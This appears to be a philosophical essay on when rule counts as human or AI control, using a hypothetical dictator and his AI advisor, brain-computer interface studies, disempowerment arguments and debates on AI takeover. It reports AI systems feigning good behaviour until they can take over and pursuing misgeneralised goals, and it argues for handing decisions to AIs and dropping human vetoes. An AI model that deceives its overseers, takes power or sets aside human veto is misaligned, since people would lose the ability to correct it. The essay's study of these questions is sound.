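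In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler objects that something could meet all four conditions and still be outside a person's mind. Gertler imagines an evil demon that gives a woman named Elsa whatever conscious beliefs it likes. The demon is always available because it never sleeps. Elsa can access the beliefs easily because they simply appear in her mind, and she endorses them automatically because she can't do otherwise. She could even have endorsed them in the past, if she once mistook the demon for a virtuous being and gave it permission to choose her beliefs. The four conditions therefore imply that the demon is part of her mind. But if Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether a demon is controlling her, she is surely wondering about something *outside* her mind.

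Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to accept that the demon is part of Elsa's mind. They could add that part of an ordinary mind, such as an addiction, can also control a person. But if part of someone's mind can control them, then showing that the advisor is part of Reeves's mind wouldn't show that Reeves is in control.

Gertler herself holds that only conscious thoughts and experiences are strictly part of the mind. This puts the notebook, the demon, the advisor and Inga's stored memories outside the mind. The boundary is clear, but it doesn't identify who is in control either, because the demon still chooses Elsa's conscious thoughts even though they are all her own.

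In another of Gertler's examples, which applies directly to AI agents, Otto programs a robot with information from his notebook, and the robot acts on it. If the robot contains some of Otto's beliefs, and beliefs can cause behaviour directly, the robot's movements seem to be Otto's behaviour. This conclusion is odd even if the robot only walks to a museum. By the same reasoning, if Reeves's advisor is part of him and orders an air strike at 3 a.m. while he is asleep, we would have to say that Reeves ordered the strike.

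Past endorsement, the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure about, may be the most useful one for deciding who is in control. Otto's notebook mostly contains things he learned and accepted himself, so in trusting it he trusts his own earlier judgement. Reeves's advisor, however, drafts orders Reeves has never considered. His general permission to draft them is like Elsa's permission to the demon, which covered beliefs she had never seen. For control, past endorsement should probably mean that the person has accepted the particular goal, with some idea of what it involves, and can later withdraw that acceptance.

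### What brain-computer interfaces show

Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine, are real examples of coupling. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study in which engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles combined one with an AI "copilot". Four participants, one of them paralysed from the waist down, wore caps that recorded electrical activity through the scalp. Software translated this activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, and the copilot used a camera to help. In one task, participants moved the cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks to set positions.

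All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the rate at which they reached targets rose 2.1-fold for those without paralysis and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant. He couldn't complete the arm task without the copilot, but with it he succeeded 93% of the time and took about six and a half minutes.

The copilot inferred what people wanted, so it did more than carry out their intentions. A researcher quoted in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* explains that it combined the decoded brain signals with the video, the nature of the task and the person's earlier movements. The person was still clearly in control, because they chose the target and the AI helped them reach it. A copilot that ignored the brain signals and guessed would pick the right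 target only about one time in eight. Choosing one of eight targets takes just three yes-or-no answers, so someone can contribute very little information and still make the whole decision.

This worked because the copilot had only a few possible intentions to choose between, and everyone could see whether it had chosen correctly. The review suggests unknown targets as a subject for future research. A request like "make the country safer" has no list of targets, and a ruler who makes it may never find out if the AI misunderstood.

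In another study, *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) asked six of the 15 people who had received an experimental implant for epilepsy what it was like to live with a device that advised them. The implant learned each patient's brain activity and warned them through a handheld device when a seizure was likely, so that they could take medicine or get somewhere safe, but it never acted by itself.

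The patients reacted differently. Four felt more confident or more in control. One, Patient 6, first found the device "like an alien" but later said "it became me", and felt that it had helped her find herself. Patient 3 had always pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist. The device kept beeping and showing red, which made her feel she had no control over what she would do, and she became very depressed. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

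Six interviews can't show how common each reaction is, and Gilbert and colleagues caution that what patients feel may not match what has happened to them. But they do show that the same device can feel like part of one person and like an intruder to another. Patient 6 also came to want different things from life after using the device, although it only predicted seizures.

People can also feel in control when the machine is making the mistakes. *Consent in flux* describes interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. One said that a robotic arm had become "my arm" by about the second day of training. When the system carried out a wrong command, users tended to blame themselves, and one got cross about not having concentrated. This is harmless with a robotic arm, but a politician who took the same attitude to an AI advisor might read a disastrous order, assume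 that it was what he had meant, and blame his own unclear thinking.

Reeves's sincere reports are therefore weak evidence about who is in charge. He may well say that the advisor only puts his own thoughts into words.

It would help to know how often people accept wrong advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls automatic endorsement the main way human-AI teams fail. The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* describes a study of 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, in which AI help improved some radiologists' performance and made others' worse, depending on context and experience. Even those who did worse had years of training in this kind of judgement. A president who reads advice on forty subjects a day is much less likely than a radiologist to spot a mistake.

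### Merging to stay in charge

Some people think coupling humans and AI much more closely is the best way to keep humans in charge. In his 2017 essay "The Merge", Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, guessed that humans would either figure out how to merge with AI or serve as its "biological bootloader" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Elon Musk has given a similar reason for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Altman later co-founded Merge Labs to develop brain-computer interfaces.

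Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which quotes Altman's essay, argues that people will probably need to augment their minds to keep up with their AI assistants. Everyone may soon have an assistant that works like a company with ten employees, then a hundred, then a thousand, and nobody could follow everything such a company did. Augmentation may not require surgery, since headphones and glasses could carry the sensors. Access to brain data might also let AI use people's tacit knowledge, the know-how they can't put into words. With enough of this data, an AI might even express someone's wishes better than the person could.

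An AI that can describe someone's wishes better than they can is attractive, but it would make control harder to judge, because the person has no better description to check the AI's against. They could feel the same recognition if the AI had invented the wish.

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) recommends merging with AI as protection against both extinction and irrelevance. On this view, the merger has already begun, because language models consist of patterns from human thought. A future hybrid could represent one person or a large group, and it wouldn't have to look human or be more biological than computational. This definition is so broad that a world run entirely by AI systems trained on human writing could count as a successful merger, although most people who want to merge with AI presumably hope to still exist afterwards.

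The devices are a long way from any of this. UCLA Samueli reports that implants are limited to small pilot trials more than two decades after their first demonstration, and that wearable devices read brain signals less reliably. Moving four blocks in six and a half minutes is an achievement for a man who otherwise couldn't have moved them by thought, but it would give nobody an advantage in running a government. Anyone who can speak or type already has a faster way to tell an AI what they want.

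AI may speed up the development of these devices, so the current state of the technology isn't a decisive objection. A more serious problem is that a faster connection wouldn't necessarily give the human part more to contribute. The editorial *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Human Augmentation* describes an early proposal by Marc Cavazza for keeping people involved. A device measures changes in the balance of activity between the two sides of the front of the brain and uses them to adjust an AI's search for a solution. The AI does the main computation while the person supervises. The person can steer the AI without slowing it down, but could hardly use such a crude signal to explain why a plan was wrong.

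### What competition does to the human part

As AI improves, human corrections become less useful. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of an AI's mistakes but also overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the AI makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions, the reviewer fixes 4 and spoils about 2, so review helps. If the AI makes only 2 mistakes, the reviewer fixes 0.8 on average and still spoils about 2, so the team would do better without the reviewer. With these numbers, review stops helping when the AI's error rate falls below about 4.8%. In practice, it might stop helping at a higher error rate, because the mistakes a very good AI still makes are probably the hardest to notice.

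Human review also takes time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand decisions over to AI, and may eventually be unable to compete. Investors will prefer companies that can copy their workers, and markets may become too fast for people to take part in. Companies and workers will also have less reason to invest in skills that AI is about to replace, so the people on each team would become less skilled as the AI improved.

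This is part of a larger argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
2. AI can replace much of that work and thought.
3. People would then have less influence, because a system that doesn't need them has less reason to serve them.
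4. Losses in one system spread to others. Companies that profit from AI, for example, can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. So humans could permanently lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

Governments illustrate the third step. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and listen to them, but a state funded by taxes from AI companies has much less reason to do so. People might still live well while their influence shrank, as in Bales's Milky Way example. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment and distinguish it from *absolute* disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs.

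The human role in software development is already changing. Estep reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its work. If Claude becomes too good for them to review its work carefully, they may only be able to direct it.

The pressure may be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises their scenario and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far, but a treaty or a disaster could interrupt progress. Their argument also depends on competition. Reeves has no serious rival after his coup, so he could spend all day on each order without losing power. If he stops editing the orders, it is probably because he trusts the advisor or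 prefers to spend his time on leisure.

Supporters of merging could point to chess, where teams of people and computers could for a time beat the strongest players and the strongest programs. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* reports that the winners of "freestyle" tournaments, in which such teams competed, had the best ways of working together but not necessarily the best player or program. Better interfaces might similarly keep the human part useful in other fields. But chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little in an ordinary game, so the example now supports the other side at least as well.

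A better reply is that people's job is to choose the goals, so they don't have to improve the AI's accuracy. A decision about whether to keep village schools open has no error rate, and being much better at running schools doesn't entitle an AI to close them. Choosing goals also takes little time. A factory owner could tell an AI once a year what the factory is for and leave everything else to it, with almost no loss of speed.

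This reply is unconvincing because some goals cost money, which affects who wins. An owner who wants to keep 200 people employed will lose business to one who only wants profit. Even if every company kept a human owner, competition could bankrupt the owners with costly goals and leave those whose goals are what the AI would have recommended anyway. Laws that applied to every competitor could prevent this, for instance by requiring all factories to employ people. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies will lobby against such laws, and that governments compete too.

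### Replacing each half in turn

A simple test can show how much each half of a pair contributes. Researchers could take the briefings behind 100 orders that Reeves and his AI advisor produced together, give them to the advisor and a different person, such as one of Reeves's generals, and count how many orders change. They could then repeat this with Reeves and a different AI system of similar ability. Clark and Chalmers anticipated the second half of this test when they observed that changing the external part of a coupled system may change its behaviour completely.

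Suppose 3 of 100 orders change when the general replaces Reeves, and 60 change when another AI replaces the advisor. So the orders depend far more on the advisor than on Reeves. If Reeves and the original advisor would change 2 orders just by going through the same briefings again, replacing Reeves has hardly any effect. Between 37 and 40 orders stay the same in both cases, perhaps because any sensible government would have given them.

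The result could still be misleading, because the 3 orders might include an invasion while the other 60 concern road repairs. It also depends on the choice of replacement, since a general who has served Reeves for years will agree with him more often than an exiled opposition leader would.

The test also can't distinguish an advisor that has taken over from one that is extremely loyal. After ten years of Reeves's edits, the advisor may know what he wants so well that the general has little left to change. We could tell the difference by seeing what happens when Reeves changes his mind. Suppose he decides to end a war. If the advisor then drafts a ceasefire proposal and helps him get a ceasefire, he is in control, even if he never edits a word. If the advisor keeps giving him reasons to fight and within days he wants the war again, the advisor is probably in control. Even this isn't conclusive,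 because a good human advisor might also talk him out of a bad ceasefire. It would help to check whether the reasons were true and whether he would still accept them after hearing from someone else.

A right of veto is even harder to measure. Suppose Reeves can block any order but has never done so. If he would refuse one in every 1,000 of the advisor's proposals, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that a sample of 100 would include none of those, and the test would miss the veto completely.

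A veto that Reeves never uses may still influence every order the advisor drafts, or it may influence none. The advisor might avoid proposing anything he would block, much as a legislature may drop a bill it expects the president to veto. Or Reeves might sign anything. Replacing him with a general who has the same veto wouldn't reveal which, because the advisor would have a similar reason to be careful with both. A better test would be to tell the advisor that nobody can block its orders any more and see whether the drafts change. Testers could also slip in a few terrible orders to see whether Reeves refuses them, with someone ready to stop the orders if he doesn't.

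A veto may stop working without anyone removing it. Estep compares the transfer of agency to a self-driving car that learns from its driver and gradually takes over, until the steering wheel and pedals no longer do anything. Reeves's veto could fail in the same way if he no longer understands the orders, or if the army's robots begin to act before he has read them. Regular practice at using the veto would help, but only if it includes bad orders that are hard to recognise.

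Testing one pair at a time can also hide the effects of a shared system. Suppose 200 ministers around the world use the same AI advisor, each makes 100 decisions, and each would get the same result as Reeves. Replacing one minister changes 3 decisions in one country, while replacing the advisor changes 12,000 of the 20,000 decisions, spread across every country. In a milder version that Gertler imagines, Otto shares his notebook with his twin Ingo, so on Clark and Chalmers's view the brothers' minds would overlap. With a shared advisor, 200 governments would overlap, and whoever updated it could change policy in all of them overnight.

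As with the company that hosted the emulated trade minister, this would be human control if executives chose the updates and closer to AI control if AI systems did, even though a human minister had signed every order.

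## How much change in values human control can survive

Suppose tests show that Nathan Reeves makes the decisions and his AI advisor doesn't. He may still want very different things from the man who took power ten years earlier. People who hope that humans stay in control usually want more than a human signature on the orders. They hope that whoever rules will care about roughly what people care about now. One argument starts from this hope and ends by casting doubt on the distinction between human and AI control:

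1. People fear an AI takeover because AI systems might have values very different from ours.
2. Our human descendants will also come to have values very different from ours.
3. So rule by AI systems and rule by our descendants differ only in degree.

Someone who accepts this could conclude that rule by distant descendants isn't worth calling human control, or that we should fear AI less.

### Hanson on our descendants

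Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that we should fear AI less because "our default future was never going to be aligned", even without AI. Human cultures can vary enormously, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, someone would see 2,500 years' worth of change between the ages of 30 and 80, about the distance between us and classical Athens. People would then live alongside descendants who were more powerful than them and didn't share their values.

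Hanson compares this with the scenario in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He finds three main differences. The AI comes from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, which he doubts can matter so much. Change is also much faster in the AI scenario, which he finds implausible. And a single AI is less likely than a whole world of new minds to respect the property of obsolete humans. But he also thinks it is "far from assured" that human descendants would let their elders retire in peace.

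On this view, much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. Hanson has found that people are vaguely optimistic until someone describes a distant future in plausible detail. In his 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, he adds that some people are prejudiced against minds made of metal.

One commenter on Hanson's post objected that his list doesn't highlight the most obvious difference, which is that all humans die in one of the scenarios. Hanson replied by asking how sure we are that human descendants wouldn't kill earlier generations if values changed that fast. Most parents accept that their children will have different politics and more power than they do, but this tolerance depends on being fairly sure that their children won't murder them.

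### What people fear about AI values

This is a problem for the first premise. In the 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith separates two fears about AI. One is that AI systems might kill people, overthrow governments and take property. The other is that they might pursue goals that leave the future with almost no value. Someone could be unworried by an AI's strange values and still object to being killed or robbed by it.

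Hanson argues that companies will train AI systems to fit into the human economy, so the systems will have human-like values. Carlsmith thinks this inference is too quick. Hanson also expects laws to restrain AI systems as they restrain people, but laws may not work if AI systems hold most of the physical power.

Power may matter as much as values. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), from the same series, Carlsmith points out that society has never depended on everyone wanting the same things. We don't know what our neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators, but checks and balances stop them from gaining that much power. A balance of power is not enough by itself, though, because somebody with power also has to care about people. A world divided between AI systems that want staples and AI systems that want thumbtacks might have no dictator and still have no place for people.

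A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives another reason to doubt that different values are the whole problem. If every additional powerful being with other values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would too. Each person has a larger share of power in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, but the commenter doubts that anyone would be better off in the smaller world. Newcomers also trade, invent things and keep each other in check.

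### Whether human values would diverge too

Carlsmith supports the second premise by asking whether a common argument about AI also applies to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be almost worthless, because two sets of values can agree in familiar cases but conflict in extreme ones. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. Both would cure a painful disease, but if they could rearrange the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

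Humans already disagree about which changes would ruin the future. Yudkowsky's examples include minds that never tire of repeating one perfect experience, and people who live in pleasant simulations without any contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with these futures. Yudkowsky also argues that reality corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct values in the same way, so an AI that thinks hard about what it wants could settle on almost any consistent set of values. If that is true of AI systems, it seems likely to be true of people too. Many people also want things mostly for themselves and their families, and these wishes conflict even when each person wants the same things.

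Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that each person should trust nobody else with the future, including the person they will be after reading a good book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than an AI that wanted only paperclips, but he also thinks nobody has yet defended the convenient assumption that humans would all agree if they thought for long enough.

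The worry depends on extreme power as well as on different values. An immortal emulation that controlled every army might reshape the universe to fit its slightly odd values, which a prime minister with the same values could not do in a five-year term.

### When a difference in degree matters

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because differences of degree can matter. A shower and a flood differ only in degree, but people don't prepare for them in the same way. There are also at least four reasons to treat change among human descendants differently.

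People may have good reasons for changing their values. Carlsmith imagines explaining to Aristotle, who defended slavery, why slavery is wrong. If Aristotle would come to agree, he would endorse our rejection of slavery, and preventing that change would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson doesn't think reason has driven much of the change in human values. But if the Greeks would be horrified by us even after understanding everything, that is an odd reason to welcome descendants who would horrify us in the same way. Nor is it a good reason that we are glad to have our own values, since, as Carlsmith notes, beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad to have theirs.

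Speed and reversibility matter too. If values change over ten generations, people have time to argue, and a later generation can return to an older idea. People lose that chance if values change over a weekend or if the new rulers kill everyone who disagrees.

Human values also probably vary less than the possible values of AI systems, because people have roughly similar bodies, brains and upbringings. Carlsmith accepts this but asks how much less variation is enough. This narrower range may also not last. One commenter on Carlsmith's series expects genetic engineering and "cyborging" to make human values much easier to change, which would weaken this reply for the rulers who are hardest to classify.

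Finally, people might need no further reason to prefer their own kind. *Alignment and succession* argues that people are entitled to have goals without justifying them in "objective" language, and that they and their lineage are entitled to go on living and holding power even if someone proves that something else would be "more optimal". This resembles the kinship that Finneron-Burns takes from Bernard Williams. A commenter asked whether the founders of AI companies could use the same permission to ignore the essay and keep building AI. They could use it to keep their goals, but not to override everyone else's right to self-defence. A greater difficulty is that this partiality doesn't settle who counts as one's own kind, since a person could feel it for biological humans, emulations of their friends, or an AI they had worked with for years.

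### Whether a human takeover would be worse

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first published in January 2025, that human values are not reliably better than AI values, so we can't assume that a human takeover would be preferable. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. Developers train AI systems to be helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. Davidson found the AI models of the time nicer, more patient and more honest than most people, so he expects an average AI to have better values than an average human.

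But we have to compare the humans who would seize power with the AI systems that would, because average humans and average AI systems don't take over the world. Davidson thinks this comparison could reverse the result, because we are much less certain what future AI systems will value. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral quality of humans averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while that of AI systems averages 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8, even though AI systems as a whole have the higher average.

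Davidson then points out that a simple cut-off like this is not quite right. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good their long-term goals are. Suppose that anyone more than one standard deviation below average in this respect for others takes over. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the expected moral quality of those who take over is

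m − 1.525 × r × s,

where m is the average moral quality of the group, s is its standard deviation, and r is the correlation between moral quality and respect for others. Humans who seize power are likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness), so r might be 0.6 for them. It might be only 0.2 for AI systems, if training can fail to make them obedient but still give them good goals. The humans then average about −0.9 and the AI systems about 0.1, so an AI takeover is less bad. If r is 0.6 for both, the AI systems average about −1.7, and a human takeover is less bad. With these numbers, the answer changes when r for AI systems is about 0.42.

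Davidson also leans towards preferring an AI takeover for other reasons. Humans can be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI. Humans are also more likely to make disastrous mistakes when dealing with threats, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid these. Two other points favour a human takeover. A dictator with unlimited wealth has less reason to mistreat people, and Davidson worries that future AI systems will mostly learn from automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, and might then fill the future with things of little value to us.

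Commenters on the LessWrong version of the article raised several objections:

- *Good behaviour in training is weak evidence.* An AI clever enough to take over would behave well until it had the chance, whatever it wanted.
- *AI systems often learn the wrong goal.* One that should have identified tumours learned to identify rulers instead. In more complex systems, the wrong goal might be one that no human would recognise.
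- *An AI takeover is more likely to cause extinction.* Almost no competent human wants everyone dead, and most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, even if it is only their fear.
- *A takeover is evidence that alignment is hard.* If alignment were easy, an AI that took over might well be nice, but it would also be less likely to take over.

The objection about hard alignment is probably the most damaging. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and AI takes over in 5% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. Ten out of eleven AI takeovers would then happen in the hard cases, so Davidson's description of nice AI systems would apply to very few of them.

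The claim that rulers need other people is weaker. One commenter replied that past conquerors had practical reasons to keep people around, and that a dictator might find AI companions funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones. Another answered that even a brutal human regime leaves some chance of a better one later, which extinction would rule out. Davidson only leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, and these objections seem strong enough to cancel that lean unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy. But he is right that being human does little to ensure that a ruler will govern well.

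### Human motives without human limits

Some of the comfort in a human takeover comes from the weaknesses of human rulers. A commenter on Davidson's article noted that they sleep, want love and approval, die, and have one body that other people can harm. Another commenter replied that someone who controls powerful AI systems might escape most of these limits.

An emulation would escape them more completely. If Reeves seized power and then uploaded, he would keep his ambition and his grudges, but copies of him could work in shifts, keep him company and replace any that an assassin destroyed. He would have the motives Davidson fears in human rulers and the permanence people fear in AI. The argument about dark triad traits applies to people who seize power, so it doesn't cover the emulated trade minister, who took office lawfully.

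An enhanced ruler would keep most ordinary human limits. Her intelligence would help her avoid the disastrous mistakes that worry Davidson, but it would also help her avoid being overthrown.

For a coupled ruler, the comparison may not make sense. Another commenter on the article observes that any human who takes over the world will see, decide and act largely through AI, and any AI that does so will come from human design and training. The commenter wonders whether a ruler who took over through a brain implant and an AI system would want things that were good, bad or "just alien and weird". We know roughly what dictators want and have some idea how language models behave, but nobody has observed what a mind combining the two wants after twenty years in power.

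### The case for handing decisions to AI

So far, keeping human values in charge has seemed desirable, if difficult. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, treats it as a loss. The name is a pseudonym of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, whose argument runs roughly like this:

1. Past societies all made terrible moral mistakes, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception.
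2. If we fixed our present values forever, we would make our mistakes permanent, as the ancient Egyptians would have done by fixing theirs.
3. If nobody fixes values, they will drift over long periods towards whatever spreads best.
4. So the best hope is that careful moral reasoning decides what replaces our values.
5. AI systems could become wiser, kinder and faster at this than people.
6. So we should eventually let such systems make most of the important decisions.

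Adelstein guesses that a world that followed a sensible compromise between moral views would have less than 10% of the value of an ideal one, and that a world nobody guided would have less than 10% of that. An unguided future would therefore lose over 99% of the possible value. These estimates depend on the assumption that value keeps growing with the number of happy minds.

Under the proposal, we would need strong evidence before the handoff that the AI systems weren't scheming, were good at philosophy, and would keep changing their minds for good reasons. They would also have to prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as how to run a company. Humans might keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. This is close to Bales's Milky Way example of disenfranchisement. Adelstein answers that most people care little about distant galaxies,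 and that digital minds could be so numerous that neglecting their interests would be far worse than taking away our vote.

Adelstein argues against letting humans keep a veto, comparing it to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

We know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, but moral reasoning has no such result to check, as Yudkowsky's point about values implies. This is the weakest part of the argument. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI has surpassed the best humans, and then asking the AI whether it has found objective moral truths. But philosophers can judge only the reasoning they can follow, and Adelstein expects the right answers to look "bizarre and alien". We might not be able to tell a bizarre truth from a bizarre mistake. If developers trained the AI to avoid strange conclusions, they could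 lock in something mediocre, a danger that Forethought lists among the topics of Adelstein's podcast with Fin Moorhouse. Moorhouse also doubts that AI systems can evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires.

Adelstein can fairly reply that nobody checks the drift of human values either. But human values drift among billions of people who disagree, while a handoff to a few similar AI systems could spread one mistake everywhere. He would like humans to be able to reverse an early handoff through some legal process. That would help only if the AI systems still obeyed the law when they thought humans were making a terrible mistake.

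*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* proposes, more modestly, that AI systems that receive power should pursue minimal goals by conservative means until they understand human values better. They would stop rogue AI systems, prevent coups and protect public debate from superhuman persuasion. They would learn what people value through interviews, even if studying brain scans would be quicker. They would postpone large projects such as expansion into space. This would provide much of the speed and competence that Adelstein wants, without requiring anyone to decide in advance that an AI has solved ethics.

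### Four possible requirements

We can use two rulers to test how much a ruler's values can change before their rule stops being human control. The emulated trade minister now leads a world government and has lived for 300 subjective years. Nobody has edited her, but after decades of argument, mostly with other fast minds, she thinks biological people shouldn't vote on anything beyond the solar system. Reeves once wanted military glory. After ten years with his advisor, he wants to replace most farmland with data centres, a wish he formed while reading briefings the advisor selected.

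| Requirement | Emulated minister | Reeves and his advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Same values as before | Fails | Fails |
| Values reached by endorsed change | Depends on what her earlier self would accept | Probably fails |
| Values within the human range | Passes | Passes |
| No requirement | Passes | Passes |

Requiring values to stay the same is too strict a test of human control. A biological senator who changed her mind about the death penalty would fail it, and so would any parliament that outlived its founders. The test would also accept an emulation reset every morning, even though she could not learn from anything that happened.

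Requiring that the person endorse the change is more plausible, provided that the *earlier* person does the endorsing. The minister's case is unusually easy to check, because technicians can start a copy from her original scan and give it her arguments. They could start 100 copies and let each discuss the question with different people. If 90 came to agree with her, regardless of whom they talked to, the arguments probably changed her mind. If only the copies that lived among fast minds agreed, she probably changed her mind because of the minds she lived among.

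Reeves has no earlier copy to ask, but we could still ask whether other, equally true briefings would have left him with his old aims. If so, the advisor's choice of what to tell him changed his mind, and he wouldn't have endorsed the change if he had understood it. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a president who makes every decision but bases them all on an AI's briefings, and calls this "decision handoff in disguise". The post itself treats handing over trust and decisions as matters of degree. That fits Reeves, who may have handed over his farm policy but not his choice of generals.

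Both rulers easily meet the requirement that their values fall within the human range, because plenty of people have wanted to restrict the vote or sacrifice farmland to industry. Stalin would meet it too, as he should, since tyranny by a human is still human control. But so would an AI with ordinary human values, so this requirement can't replace a test of ancestry or of who decides. The range also has to be defined by a fixed population. If modified people count towards it, any modified ruler will fall within it, however strange their values are.

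If human control requires no continuity of values, values play no part in the classification. Hanson comes close to this position, and *The standard case for delaying AI* applies similar reasoning to the value of the future. It argues that even if AI systems drove humans to extinction, civilisation would continue under AI control, so not all future moral value would necessarily be lost. That may be true, but a future can be valuable without being under human control. Without a values requirement, the minister's rule counts as human control on the descent criterion, however much she has changed. Reeves's rule counts only if he still makes the decisions, and his new enthusiasm for data centres is some evidence that he doesn't.
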